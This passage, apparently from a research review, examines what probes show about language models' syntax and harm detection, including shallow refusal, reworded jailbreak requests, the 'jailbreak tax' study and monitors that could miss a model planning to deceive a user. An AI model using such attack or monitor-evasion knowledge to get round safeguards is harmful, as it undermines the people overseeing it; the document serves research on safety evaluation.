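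However, the probe ignores the direction and type of each link. "Cat" and "dog" are each one link from "chased" in both "The cat chased the dog" and "The dog chased the cat", so a perfect score doesn't show that the model represents who chased whom. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to measure each word's depth in the tree, and it found the root about 90% of the time in BERT-large. But depth doesn't distinguish a subject from an object either, since both usually attach directly to the verb. The Polar Probe, a later extension, does better in principle because it also predicts the direction and type of each link.

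### Distance matters more than depth

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined which sentences structural and Polar probes get wrong. They trained the probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, then tested them on ordinary web text and 80,000 artificial sentences.

Accuracy fell as linked words got further apart and deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, the probes did no better than distances between the raw activations. Accuracy also fell when adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words was enough to lower it by about 40 percentage points. The words' predictability had little effect.

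In centre-embedded sentences, the probes surprisingly found the most deeply nested subjects and verbs more accurately than the outer ones, because the nested pairs are closer together. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" is one position from "protects", "cat" is five from "chases", and "mouse" is nine from "moves". Depth also reduced accuracy, though less than distance did. When Diego-Simón and colleagues looked only at the innermost pair, whose words are always adjacent, accuracy fell as they added more clauses around it. Hardt found the same order in GPT-4's answers, which were better for the innermost clause than for the next one out.

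The probes also failed on much easier sentences. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. They did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so either could agree with the verb.

Language models are usually good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is hard to do without finding the subject. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the models misread such sentences. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) collects published scores on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which a model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Median accuracy was above 85% for every category of agreement. A model that lost track of the subject after one prepositional phrase should do worse than that, although many BLiMP items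 are simple.

Much of the error therefore probably lies in the probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training text were between neighbouring words, which would bias a probe towards such links. The model may also store structure in a form that a single matrix can't recover. But they don't rule out that the models sometimes encode the structure wrongly. For the same reasons, a low probe score on a long, nested request would be weak evidence that the model failed to understand it.

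### How nesting changes the activations

Baroni and colleagues, who found that centre-embedded sentences were harder for models to predict, also looked for signs of complexity without a trained probe. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the models' activations, which is the number of independent quantities needed to locate each point in a set. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper are spread through three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate each one on the sheet. Sentences that require a model to track more kinds of information should produce activations with a higher intrinsic dimension.

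Baroni and colleagues estimated it from the distances between each sentence's activations and those of its two nearest neighbours. They used only the last token of each sentence and repeated the measurement at every layer of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

One comparison used sentences that differed in little more than a conjunction. In "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", the two clauses are joined as equals. Replacing "and" with "that" puts the second clause inside the first. The models' representations of the two kinds of sentence had similar intrinsic dimensions in the early layers. In most models, the nested sentences had a higher dimension from around the middle layers onward, starting near the layers where the dimension peaks for ordinary text. If the models were reacting only to the different conjunction, one would expect the gap to appear in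 the first layers.

Centre-embedding, by contrast, raised the dimension only before those middle layers. Afterwards, the difference disappeared or, in four of the six models, reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest this is because the sentences end differently. "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" ends inside the nested clause, while "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" ends in the main clause. The last token therefore reflects its own place in the sentence as well as the complexity of the whole.

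A higher dimension shows that the activations vary in more ways, but not that the model understood the sentence. Baroni and colleagues came closer to testing understanding by measuring how well the activations for one version of a sentence predict those for the other. In five of the six models, the nested sentences with "that" predicted the sentences with "and" better than the reverse. This makes sense because "that" adds the information that the second clause is what the blacksmith is babbling.

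Centre-embedded sentences and their easier versions predicted each other about equally well, which Baroni and colleagues take as a sign that the models represent their shared meaning. But all the paired sentences had very similar activations, at least partly because they share nearly all their words. Comparing them with "The potters that advised the politicians were waiting", which has the same words but a different meaning, would be more informative.

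They also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word. This generally changed more predictions for sentences with "that" than for those with "and". In four models, the effect on the nested sentences was especially strong in the middle layers. Those layers therefore contribute to the model's predictions for nested sentences, though removing a layer removes everything it does, not just its processing of structure. Centre-embedding made no comparable difference.

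### Does a better tree mean better grammar?

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, most often from the middle layers. Probes succeeded about equally often for every kind of grammar, but the models' own performance varied. On the BLiMP benchmark, the models did well on agreement but worse on tasks that involve both grammar and meaning, such as identifying which noun a pronoun refers to or which roles a verb assigns. If probes measured what models use, the two patterns should look more alike. Only 19% of the studies changed something inside a model to see whether its behaviour changed too.

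*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models rely on the trees that probes find. If they do, models with more accurate trees should do better on tests of grammar. The researchers trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and none significantly predicted the models' overall scores on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena, the probes significantly predicted scores on only one, the choice between words like "themselves" and "herself". Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe that measured only similarity in word meaning predicted scores on another phenomenon.

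They then looked at the link that should matter most in each sentence, such as the one between subject and verb in a test of agreement. In three of four difficult sets of sentences, the probe's result on that link matched the model's result on the sentence (both right or both wrong) only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, which is about what chance would produce. For example, if a probe found the link in half the sentences and the model got 80% of them right, with no relation between the two, their results would still match in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of cases.

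Thirty-two models are too few to rule out a modest relation, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations. The models may not use the trees that the probes recover, or they may use a different representation of structure that the probes miss. In either case, recovering an accurate tree doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Right answers from word overlap

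BERT is an early example of a model that apparently had the information it needed but didn't use it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models relied on three shortcuts, and they wrote a test called HANS on which the shortcuts often give the wrong answer.

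| Shortcut | First sentence | What the shortcut wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any sentence built from the same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Accept any unbroken stretch of the sentence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete part of the parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

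BERT scored 84% on MNLI, the standard benchmark it was trained on. On examples where the shortcuts failed, BERT and three other models mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got every example wrong when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, but hadn't learned from its MNLI training how to apply that distinction to inference. Another researcher had found that the same version of BERT was good at subject–verb agreement, which requires the distinction. The MNLI training set contained 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it.

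Klerings and colleagues' account of refusal is much like this, and the remedies were similar too. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set, and BERT then did very well on the test. In another run, they left out the examples where the first sentence is passive and the second follows from it. BERT got none of that kind right on the test, probably because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive. Training on varied refusals could also replace one shortcut with another.

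Later models do better on HANS, but sometimes only when the prompt includes examples. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. Larger models did better than smaller ones. The models did poorly without examples and much better with even one. Much like GPT-4 in Hardt's experiments, they had an ability that the question alone didn't bring out.

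Shortcuts haven't disappeared either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from inference questions and measured how much of a system's performance above chance survived:

R = 100 × (s − c) / (s₀ − c)

Here s is the score without nouns, s₀ the score on the intact questions and c the score from guessing. A model that falls from 90% to 67% on questions with three possible answers keeps 100 × (67 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3), or about 59%. Every system that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 72% on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool models.

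Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the difference. Eight large language models showed the same pattern on new questions they could not have seen, and kept more of their performance when the questions had MNLI's style. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on the two benchmarks (43% and 38%), though it answered only 400 questions from each.

These results show that current models can still use shortcuts, but not that they depend on them when they have the full sentence. A model might read an intact question properly and rely on leftover cues only when the nouns are gone. Unlike the models of 2019, current models can often use sentence structure when a task demands it. It is harder to tell from their answers whether they do so on a particular question.

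### Following a parse through the model

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) examines the internals of two models to see which information they use to process garden-path sentences. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" is the object of "signed" if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. Similarly, "The guitarist knew the song" can end there or continue with "was too long".

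The researchers measured a model's preferred reading, m, as the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features behind that preference. Like Klerings and colleagues, they estimated each feature's influence from a gradient, but they multiplied it by the feature's activation, a, to predict the effect of switching the feature off:

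effect ≈ a × (∂m/∂a)

If the feature's activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.1, switching the feature off should lower m by about 0.2. The gradient can change as the activation falls to zero, so Hanna and Mueller averaged it over several intermediate activations.

They did most of this work on Pythia-70m, a very small model, and repeated it on the larger Gemma-2-2b. In Pythia, they found 65 influential features for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for sentences like the one about the guitarist, and interpreted them all by hand. Many features in the later layers responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses, but most were word detectors in the early layers. One feature responded only to "the", which appears in both readings and shouldn't favour either, but the feature affected the model's preference.

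Steering confirmed that the grammatical features affected which reading Pythia preferred. For the politician sentences, Hanna and Mueller turned up the features for subjects, turned off those for objects and moved the signal for the end of the clause back to the verb. Pythia then switched to the reading it had disfavoured. The opposite changes to subject and object features helped to reverse its preference for the guitarist sentences, and changing random features had no effect. This is evidence that a model's representation of structure changes what it writes next, which few probing studies provide.

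Pythia also represented both readings at once. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active, which could not happen if each sentence activated features for only one. A separate probe for parse trees also gave some probability to both readings. However, Hanna and Mueller distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it, and their evidence supports only the first, so the model may not recognise that the readings conflict.

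The sets of features they found, called circuits, are far from complete. They checked this by measuring faithfulness, which compares a circuit working alone with the whole model:

F = (m of the circuit − m with everything off) / (m of the full model − m with everything off)

Here m is the difference between the two continuations' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the model's whole preference. Pythia's circuits scored 0.20 on the guitarist sentences and 3.48 on the politician sentences. If the logit difference were 0 with everything off and 2 in the full model, the first circuit would produce 0.4 and the second nearly 7. The first is therefore missing most of what creates the preference, and the second is missing features that weaken it. Faithfulness close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia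 and more than 1,000 in Gemma. The steering results show that the features influence the models, but the circuits don't fully explain how either model parses sentences.

### The same sentence, a different decision

Hanna and Mueller then gave the models complete garden-path sentences with yes/no questions about what had happened. Pythia tended to give the same answer to every question. Gemma got 83.3% right for the guitarist type and 70.9% for the politician type, where guessing would get 50%.

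Gemma seems to have made little use of its earlier parse when answering the questions. The features that guided its reading and those behind its answers overlapped by 0% for the guitarist type and 0.2% for the politician type, and steering the grammatical features barely changed its accuracy. The most influential features for the questions mainly promoted "Yes" or "No", and those for "Yes" often responded to phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course".

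The zero overlap shows that Gemma's answers did not rely much on the particular features that had guided its reading, but the parse may still have played a part in them. The researchers selected the features that most affected the choice between "Yes" and "No", so general features for agreeing and disagreeing were bound to rank highly. Because the circuits were so incomplete, information about the parse could also have passed through many weaker features. Or Gemma might have turned the parse into a representation of the events and answered from that, without using the subject and object detectors again. It got most of the answers right, so it must have used some information about the sentences, even if part of that was only knowledge of what usually happens.

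None of these studies tested refusal, so applying them to it is an inference. They do suggest that a model can parse a sentence correctly, and even use that parse to choose its next words, without using it in a later decision. In the earlier example, a cooking assistant should decline to give a peanut sauce recipe because the smell disgusts the guest. The assistant could correctly represent "guest" as the object of "disgusts" and still decide from "peanut sauce" alone. BERT's failures suggest that this might happen when words and phrasing predict the right decision in nearly all the training examples, because training then does little to connect the decision to the finer structure of the sentence.

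The gap between what a model represents about sentence structure and what it uses could lead it to miss that a request is harmful, or to understand the request but base its refusal on shallow features. The garden-path experiments can't show which happens, because their questions had nothing to do with harm.

The inference is also limited because refusal doesn't need to use grammatical features directly if the model has already turned them into a representation of what the request asks for. A more direct test would steer the subject and object features in requests where the harm depends on who does what to whom. If the harm signal and the refusals changed along with the model's reading of the request, the parse would be affecting both. If the model's answers followed the new reading but its refusals didn't, that would be good evidence that it used sentence structure to write answers but not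 to decide whether to refuse.

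## What probes for harmfulness measure

The shallow-refusal explanation requires that models recognise the harm in a request and answer anyway. The main evidence that they recognise it in reworded requests comes from a probe that Klerings and colleagues trained on commands. The probe did about as well on requests in seven other grammatical forms, so they concluded that the models still recognised the harm and that something else was preventing refusal. If they are right, the models didn't misread those requests. But a probe can pick out harmful requests that the model hasn't understood, for example by detecting alarming words.

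### One probe and eight forms

The probe works on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests as the team's other experiments. At every layer, Klerings and colleagues averaged a request's activations over its tokens and subtracted the mean of the training requests. They then found the centroid, or average position, of the harmful training requests and of the harmless ones. The score of a new request at that layer is

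s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

where h is the request's averaged activation, the two μ's are the centroids, and cos is cosine similarity. They averaged s over all the layers, and the probe classifies a request as harmful if the result is zero or higher.

If the training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, subtracting the mean leaves the two centroids exactly opposite each other. The probe is then a version of the difference of means and can fail in the same way. In the earlier two-number example, the harmful requests were also more command-like. Centring moves the centroids to (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2), and the harmful question from (5, 0) to (2.5, −3). The question's score is −0.23 − 0.23 = −0.46, so the probe misclassifies it as harmless.

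Klerings and colleagues guarded against this by training the probe only on commands. Harmful and harmless training requests then had the same grammatical mood, so the probe couldn't learn that commands are harmful. They used 70% of the commands for training and tested the probe on the remaining 60 requests in all eight forms. Accuracy was around 70% for every form, compared with 50% for guessing, while attack success in the same models varied widely.

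### How much an accuracy of 70% can show

A single set of 60 test requests gives only a rough estimate. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 60) ≈ 0.059

so the 95% margin is about 12 points either way. The true accuracy for one form could be anywhere from 58% to 82%.

Klerings and colleagues averaged their results over several splits of the data, which brings more of the requests into the test sets. But each form has only 200 requests, so the margin of error can't fall much below 6 points however many splits they use. Their error bars show how much accuracy varied between splits, not how uncertain the average is.

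Comparisons between forms are more precise, because every form contains the same requests. Only requests that the probe classifies differently in the two forms add uncertainty. If the probe classified 20 of the 200 requests differently, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points. So a large drop in accuracy for conditionals is unlikely, but a drop of a few points is possible.

More seriously, accuracy can stay the same while the harm signal weakens. Suppose a test set has 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests. When they are written as commands, the probe classifies 24 harmful and 18 harmless requests correctly. When they are written as conditionals, the probe's harm score for every request drops a little, and it classifies 18 harmful and 24 harmless requests correctly. Accuracy is 70% both times, but the probe misses twice as many harmful requests with conditionals. Gemma-2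 2B's refusals shifted in much the same way between commands and conditionals.

The average score of the harmful requests in each form would show whether the harm signal weakened, but Klerings and colleagues report only accuracy.

The probe was also less accurate than Gemma's refusals on the same requests, so it probably misses some of the information that models use to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. That information might be less stable across forms than what the probe picks up.

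### Probes that fail on new data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made a broader case against harm probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last token's activations in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one dataset of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. On harmful requests from two other datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points. In the worst case, a probe for Gemma-3 27B fell from 99.4% to zero and classified every harmful request in HarmBench as harmless.

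Part of this fall may come from the threshold, the score above which a probe classifies a request as harmful. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) set a threshold that detected 90% of the harmful requests in one dataset but only 19 to 34% in another. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more often than not, so their scores still contained some useful information.

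But a bad threshold can't explain all of Wang and colleagues' results. In 9 of their 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of the harmless requests in a new set of ordinary instructions. If the probe had ranked the harmful requests above the harmless ones, it would have flagged at least as large a share of the harmful ones at any threshold.

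Grammatical form is a likely cause. Most of the harmful training requests were questions, and most of the harmless ones were commands. AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of harmful commands, so a probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would classify those commands as harmless. Training only on commands, as Klerings and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

The datasets were also easy to tell apart by their words. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95%. This doesn't show that the probes relied on vocabulary, but probes on the first layer were already 94 to 98% accurate in the three models tested, before the models could have done much parsing.

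Wang and colleagues tested what the probes relied on by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, a question about how to make something dangerous might become a question about how to make bread. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless requests in a different sentence pattern. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of probes whose harmless training data was Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

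| Model | Source of the harmful requests | Original data | Harmless content, same pattern | Harmless content, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

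When harmless requests kept the original sentence pattern, the probes flagged about two-thirds to four-fifths of them as malicious. One caption in the paper says accuracy stayed high on these requests, but its numbers show that accuracy was low. Something about the pattern, or about the words GPT-4o left in place, was enough to make the probes flag them.

The recovery in the last column is harder to interpret. A probe that classifies anything unlike its harmful training data as harmless would also get these requests right, without detecting harmlessness itself. There is no comparison with harmful requests reworded in the same way. If the probes also classified those as harmless, they would be detecting very little besides the sentence pattern.

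### Matched topics, shared words

Klerings and colleagues made something close to that missing comparison. They reworded the harmful requests, and their probe still detected them about as well as before. Their harmless requests also covered similar subjects to the harmful ones. A probe therefore could not succeed just by separating dangerous topics from everyday ones, or one dataset's phrasing from another's. Their probe was about 70% accurate, compared with more than 98% for ordinary harm probes. This suggests that much of the ordinary probes' success comes from differences in topic and phrasing, although the probes and the amount of training data also differed.

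This answers part of Wang and colleagues' criticism, but vocabulary remains a problem because two requests on the same subject can still differ in a few words that indicate which one is harmful. "Write a guide to feeding lilies to cats" and "Write a guide to keeping lilies away from cats" are both commands about lilies and cats, but only the first contains "feeding". The word would probably remain if that request became a question, a conditional or a noun phrase. A classifier that responded to "feeding" would do equally well on every form without using sentence structure.

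Averaging the activations over all the tokens makes this more likely, since each token's activations carry much information about the word itself. But Chang and colleagues found that in two of three pretraining runs, harm scores at the last token depended largely on which token ended the instruction. Commands usually end in a full stop and questions in a question mark, so a last-token score might change with grammatical form just because the punctuation changes.

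An easy check would be to train a word-count classifier on the same commands and test it on the same eight forms. If it also stayed near 70%, the probe's stability would no longer be evidence that the model recognises harm across forms. Klerings and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

Tsatsos compared harm probes on four base models with text-only classifiers. He used XSTest, in which both the harmful and the harmless requests contain alarming words, as in the harmless "How can I kill a Python process?" He measured AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93, and the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes scored only 0.67 to 0.84, and the text-only classifier scored 0.64. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming requests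 in OR-Bench.

Harm probes can do better than counting words, but how much better depends on the test. Even a clear advantage doesn't show that they use sentence structure, because it could come from the meanings of individual words. A language model learns in pretraining that "neighbour" is more like "person" than like "process", which a text classifier can't learn from a few hundred requests.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word counts alone reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks. For distinguishing positive from negative sentiment, they reached 0.83, while a method based on activations reached 0.97. Sentiment can depend on how words combine, as in "not bad", which contains a negative word but has a positive meaning. Most benchmarks for harm seem to contain few cases like this, so a probe can do well on them without using the meaning of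 the whole sentence.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured a harm score at the last token in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The score was close to zero in about the first eight layers and then rose steadily, and the pattern held for paraphrases and in three other models. This rise fits the view that the model works out the harm, but a signal based only on vocabulary could build up in the same way, because the last token contains nothing about the earlier words until attention brings that information in.

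### The same words with the roles reversed

The most direct way to separate vocabulary from structure is to use pairs of requests that contain the same words but give the people or things in them different roles. Suppose an assistant has been told to keep Ben's surprise party secret from him. It can safely act on "Remind Anna to hide the cake from Ben", but it should decline "Remind Ben to hide the cake from Anna", because the reminder could tell Ben about the party.

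A probe that scores requests only by which words they contain will give these two the same score, so it will get one right and the other wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. Rewording both as conditionals, such as "If Anna needed reminding to hide the cake from Ben, what would the message say?", would not change that. A probe that stayed well above 50% in every form would have to be using more than vocabulary.

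It might still be using word order, since the person to remind always comes first in these examples. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by varying role and position separately. A set could include "The doctor treated the nurse", "The nurse was treated by the doctor", "The nurse treated the doctor" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse". The doctor gives the treatment in the first two sentences and receives it in the last two, and comes first in one sentence of each pair.

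They trained probes to identify these roles in Qwen3.6 27B and two Gemma-3 models, then tested them on pairs of people left out of training. Accuracy was close to perfect with the full activations but near chance with only the "workspace", a small part of the activations that researchers can translate into words and have proposed for monitoring what a model is thinking. A random part of the same size carried more information about roles than the workspace did. They also trained more flexible probes to check that the simple ones weren't too weak.

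Current models therefore represent who did what to whom, at least in short sentences, but a probe that reads the wrong part of the activations can miss it. Dawlah and colleagues note that a monitor based on the workspace could fail to distinguish a model planning to deceive a user from a user planning to deceive a model.

The centroid score that Klerings and colleagues used may have a similar weakness, because roles have only a small effect on overall similarity. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared "The lawyer saved the author" with the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning, and with "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same structure but the opposite roles. In all four models tested, the sentence with reversed roles was more similar to the original than the passive was, and averaging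 over tokens gave much the same result. People judged the passive to be more similar.

These were older models without chat training, including BERT and Llama 2 7B. Denning and colleagues also trained classifiers to find role information in subsets of the activations. Most were less than 60% accurate on sentence structures they had not seen, but one trained on a single attention head in BERT reached 79%. BERT had extracted the roles, even though they barely affected the similarity between whole sentences. A score based on the cosine similarity of averaged activations could easily be almost the same for two role-reversed requests, whether or not the model understood the difference.

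If the harm probe responds only to individual words, its stable accuracy is little evidence of whether a model misread a request or missed its harm, because information about the words reaches the activations either way. If the probe responds to the meaning of dangerous words, its accuracy is at least some evidence that the model registers harm, since many test requests name a harmful act outright. But it wouldn't show that the model worked out who was to do what to whom. Pairs of requests with reversed roles would distinguish these possibilities, but only where the roles matter. Swapping the nouns in "Write a guide to feeding lilies to cats", for example, produces nonsense.

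*The Illusion of Intent*, a recent paper on harm probes, reports that AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe with no information would score 0.5, so these probes were ranking harmless requests above harmful ones almost every time. Removing the words seems to have taken away useful cues and left misleading ones. Standard probes also did poorly on pairs of requests the researchers built to share vocabulary but differ in intent. Training on such pairs helped in a small pilot study.

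Another approach is to choose requests that word counts can't classify. *Which Words a Model Fears* did this with 161,430 harmful prompts, in each round keeping the half that a word-count classifier had most trouble separating from harmless prompts. This removes easy clues, but it may also favour harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, because the harm labels came from the original dataset.

### Control tasks

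A probe may also score well because it has learned the task by itself, using activations that merely identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word a random label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be a verb and "run" always a noun. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. They then defined

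selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe for parts of speech in ELMo was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The neural network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech better than the linear probe suggests, because the network could memorise almost any set of labels.

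*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it has only one label in the control task. The best probe for the control task is therefore one that only memorises, which may be a poor standard for judging probes on real grammar.

The main limitation of testing harm probes against shuffled labels is that this can confirm a probe has found a real pattern in the data, but not that the pattern is harm. The test requests are new, so a probe trained on shuffled labels can't succeed by memorising its training examples, and the centroid probe is too simple to memorise much. The shuffled-label probe should therefore score about 50%. A probe trained on the true labels will look selective by comparison even if it relies entirely on vocabulary, because alarming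 words predict those labels.

*Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether benchmark questions were in a model's training data, requires two controls for this reason. One uses random labels, and the other is the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences alone. Probes for harmfulness need both controls, and the surface classifier is the more demanding test.

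### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that passed all these tests wouldn't show whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires steering or a similar intervention. Klerings and colleagues steered features for grammatical form, but not the signal their harm probe measures. Zhao and colleagues steered a harmfulness direction, which changed the model's answers about whether a request was harmful. This is better evidence that the model uses the signal, though they didn't compare grammatical forms.

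In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. The researchers then changed a single later decision about the model's path through its layers. In the cases they describe, this reversed whether the model behaved safely, even though the probe had strongly identified the prompt as harmful. This supports the idea that a model can detect harm without refusing, but it doesn't show that rewording a request has the same effect as changing the model's path directly.

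Causal tests can also trace the influence of a single word. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) replaced "good" with "explicit" in requests such as "Recommend a good movie I can watch this weekend", and the model's behaviour changed significantly. The researchers traced the effect to early layers using activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. Other work has linked these layers to individual words and their immediate context. The researchers conclude that such words may trigger safety behaviour regardless of the wider context. However, "explicit" also changes what the person is asking for, so the model isn't necessarily wrong to respond to it.

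Role-reversed pairs would avoid that difficulty. Researchers could copy the activations that encode the roles in "Remind Ben to hide the cake from Anna" into "Remind Anna to hide the cake from Ben", without changing the words, and check whether the harm score and the decision to decline both changed.

If a model still refused after one harmfulness direction was removed, that wouldn't prove that information about harm was irrelevant to refusal. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states the general point: "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A model may hold the same information along several directions, so it might be reading the harm from another one. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether any of the information was left.

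## What answers and refusals show about understanding

Researchers can't probe the activations of most commercial models, so they can judge those models only by their answers and refusals. They often infer that a model must have understood a complex request if it gave a correct, on-topic reply.

Suppose someone asks in a long, tangled sentence how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the model explains how. A model that had misread the sentence would sometimes explain something else, such as how to dye wool, or ask what the person meant. If the model regularly answers complex requests correctly, it is probably not doing so by luck.

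How much parsing a correct reply takes depends on the request. "Remove", "wine" and "wool carpet" suggest only one sensible question, so a model could answer it from the main words. That wouldn't work for a sum, where the same main words can lead to different answers. "Anna has five apples and gives Ben two" leaves Anna with three, while "Anna has five apples and Ben gives her two" leaves her with seven. Many harmful requests are more like the carpet question, so a useful answer to one shows that the model found the right aim, but not that it parsed the sentence.

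The answer also doesn't show what the model understood when it decided not to refuse. A chat model that doesn't reason first mostly makes that decision in its opening words, and everything it writes then becomes part of its input. By the third sentence of advice about the carpet, that input includes a plain statement of the request. *HARC* found that a missing harm signal could return during the answer, and comprehension might also come late. Very short replies avoid this problem. If a model immediately gives the right letter for a multiple-choice question, its own reply can't have helped it understand the question.

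### How much accuracy jailbroken answers lose

Few people can judge whether the answer to a harmful question is correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers, mainly school maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions. They trained some models to refuse the topic through fine-tuning and instructed others to refuse it in the system prompt. They also rewrote maths problems to be about crime, so that a model's existing safety training made it refuse. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were correct.

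The "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy that goes missing:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

The original accuracy is the model's score before the researchers made it refuse. The jailbroken accuracy excludes refusals, so an attack that seldom works can still have a tax of zero. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of the school maths problems right, so a tax of 91% would reduce its accuracy to about 8%.

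If models comply because they have misread the request, their answers should often be wrong, and the most successful attacks should tend to reduce accuracy the most. If models miss the harm, or their refusal is shallow, there is no reason to expect accuracy to fall. Changes in accuracy can therefore be evidence for or against misreading, but they can't distinguish between the other two explanations.

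Nikolić and colleagues found taxes ranging from about zero to 92%. The tax was low for attacks that added instructions or examples around an unchanged question, and highest when a second language model rewrote the prompt. Success rate and tax had no clear relation across attacks, although the most successful attacks had a slightly higher tax on the biology questions in the largest model. These results are evidence against misreading as the usual reason jailbreaks work.

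A high tax is harder to interpret, because the second model may have dropped or altered part of the question. Even a model that understood the rewritten question perfectly would then answer incorrectly. In some attacks, Nikolić and colleagues told the second model to leave the core of the question intact, but one of those attacks still had among the highest taxes on school maths. The second model may have ignored the instruction, or the story it put around the question may have distracted the model under attack.

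Their control for the crime problems shows how much rewriting alone can lower accuracy. They rewrote each problem again with unicorns, potions and other harmless oddities, and kept the crime version only if the model could solve the harmless one. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95% of the original school problems but only 52% of the unicorn versions. Even with this control, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy under attack.

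One example concerns a worker who gets several raises. The model correctly worked out that he earned 20 kilograms of cargo more than a colleague. After a jailbreak got it to answer the crime version, it split the shipments wrongly between pay rates and arrived at 7. It evidently understood what the question was about. It is hard to say whether it misread a detail or made a reasoning error, and the jailbreak tax counts both kinds of error.

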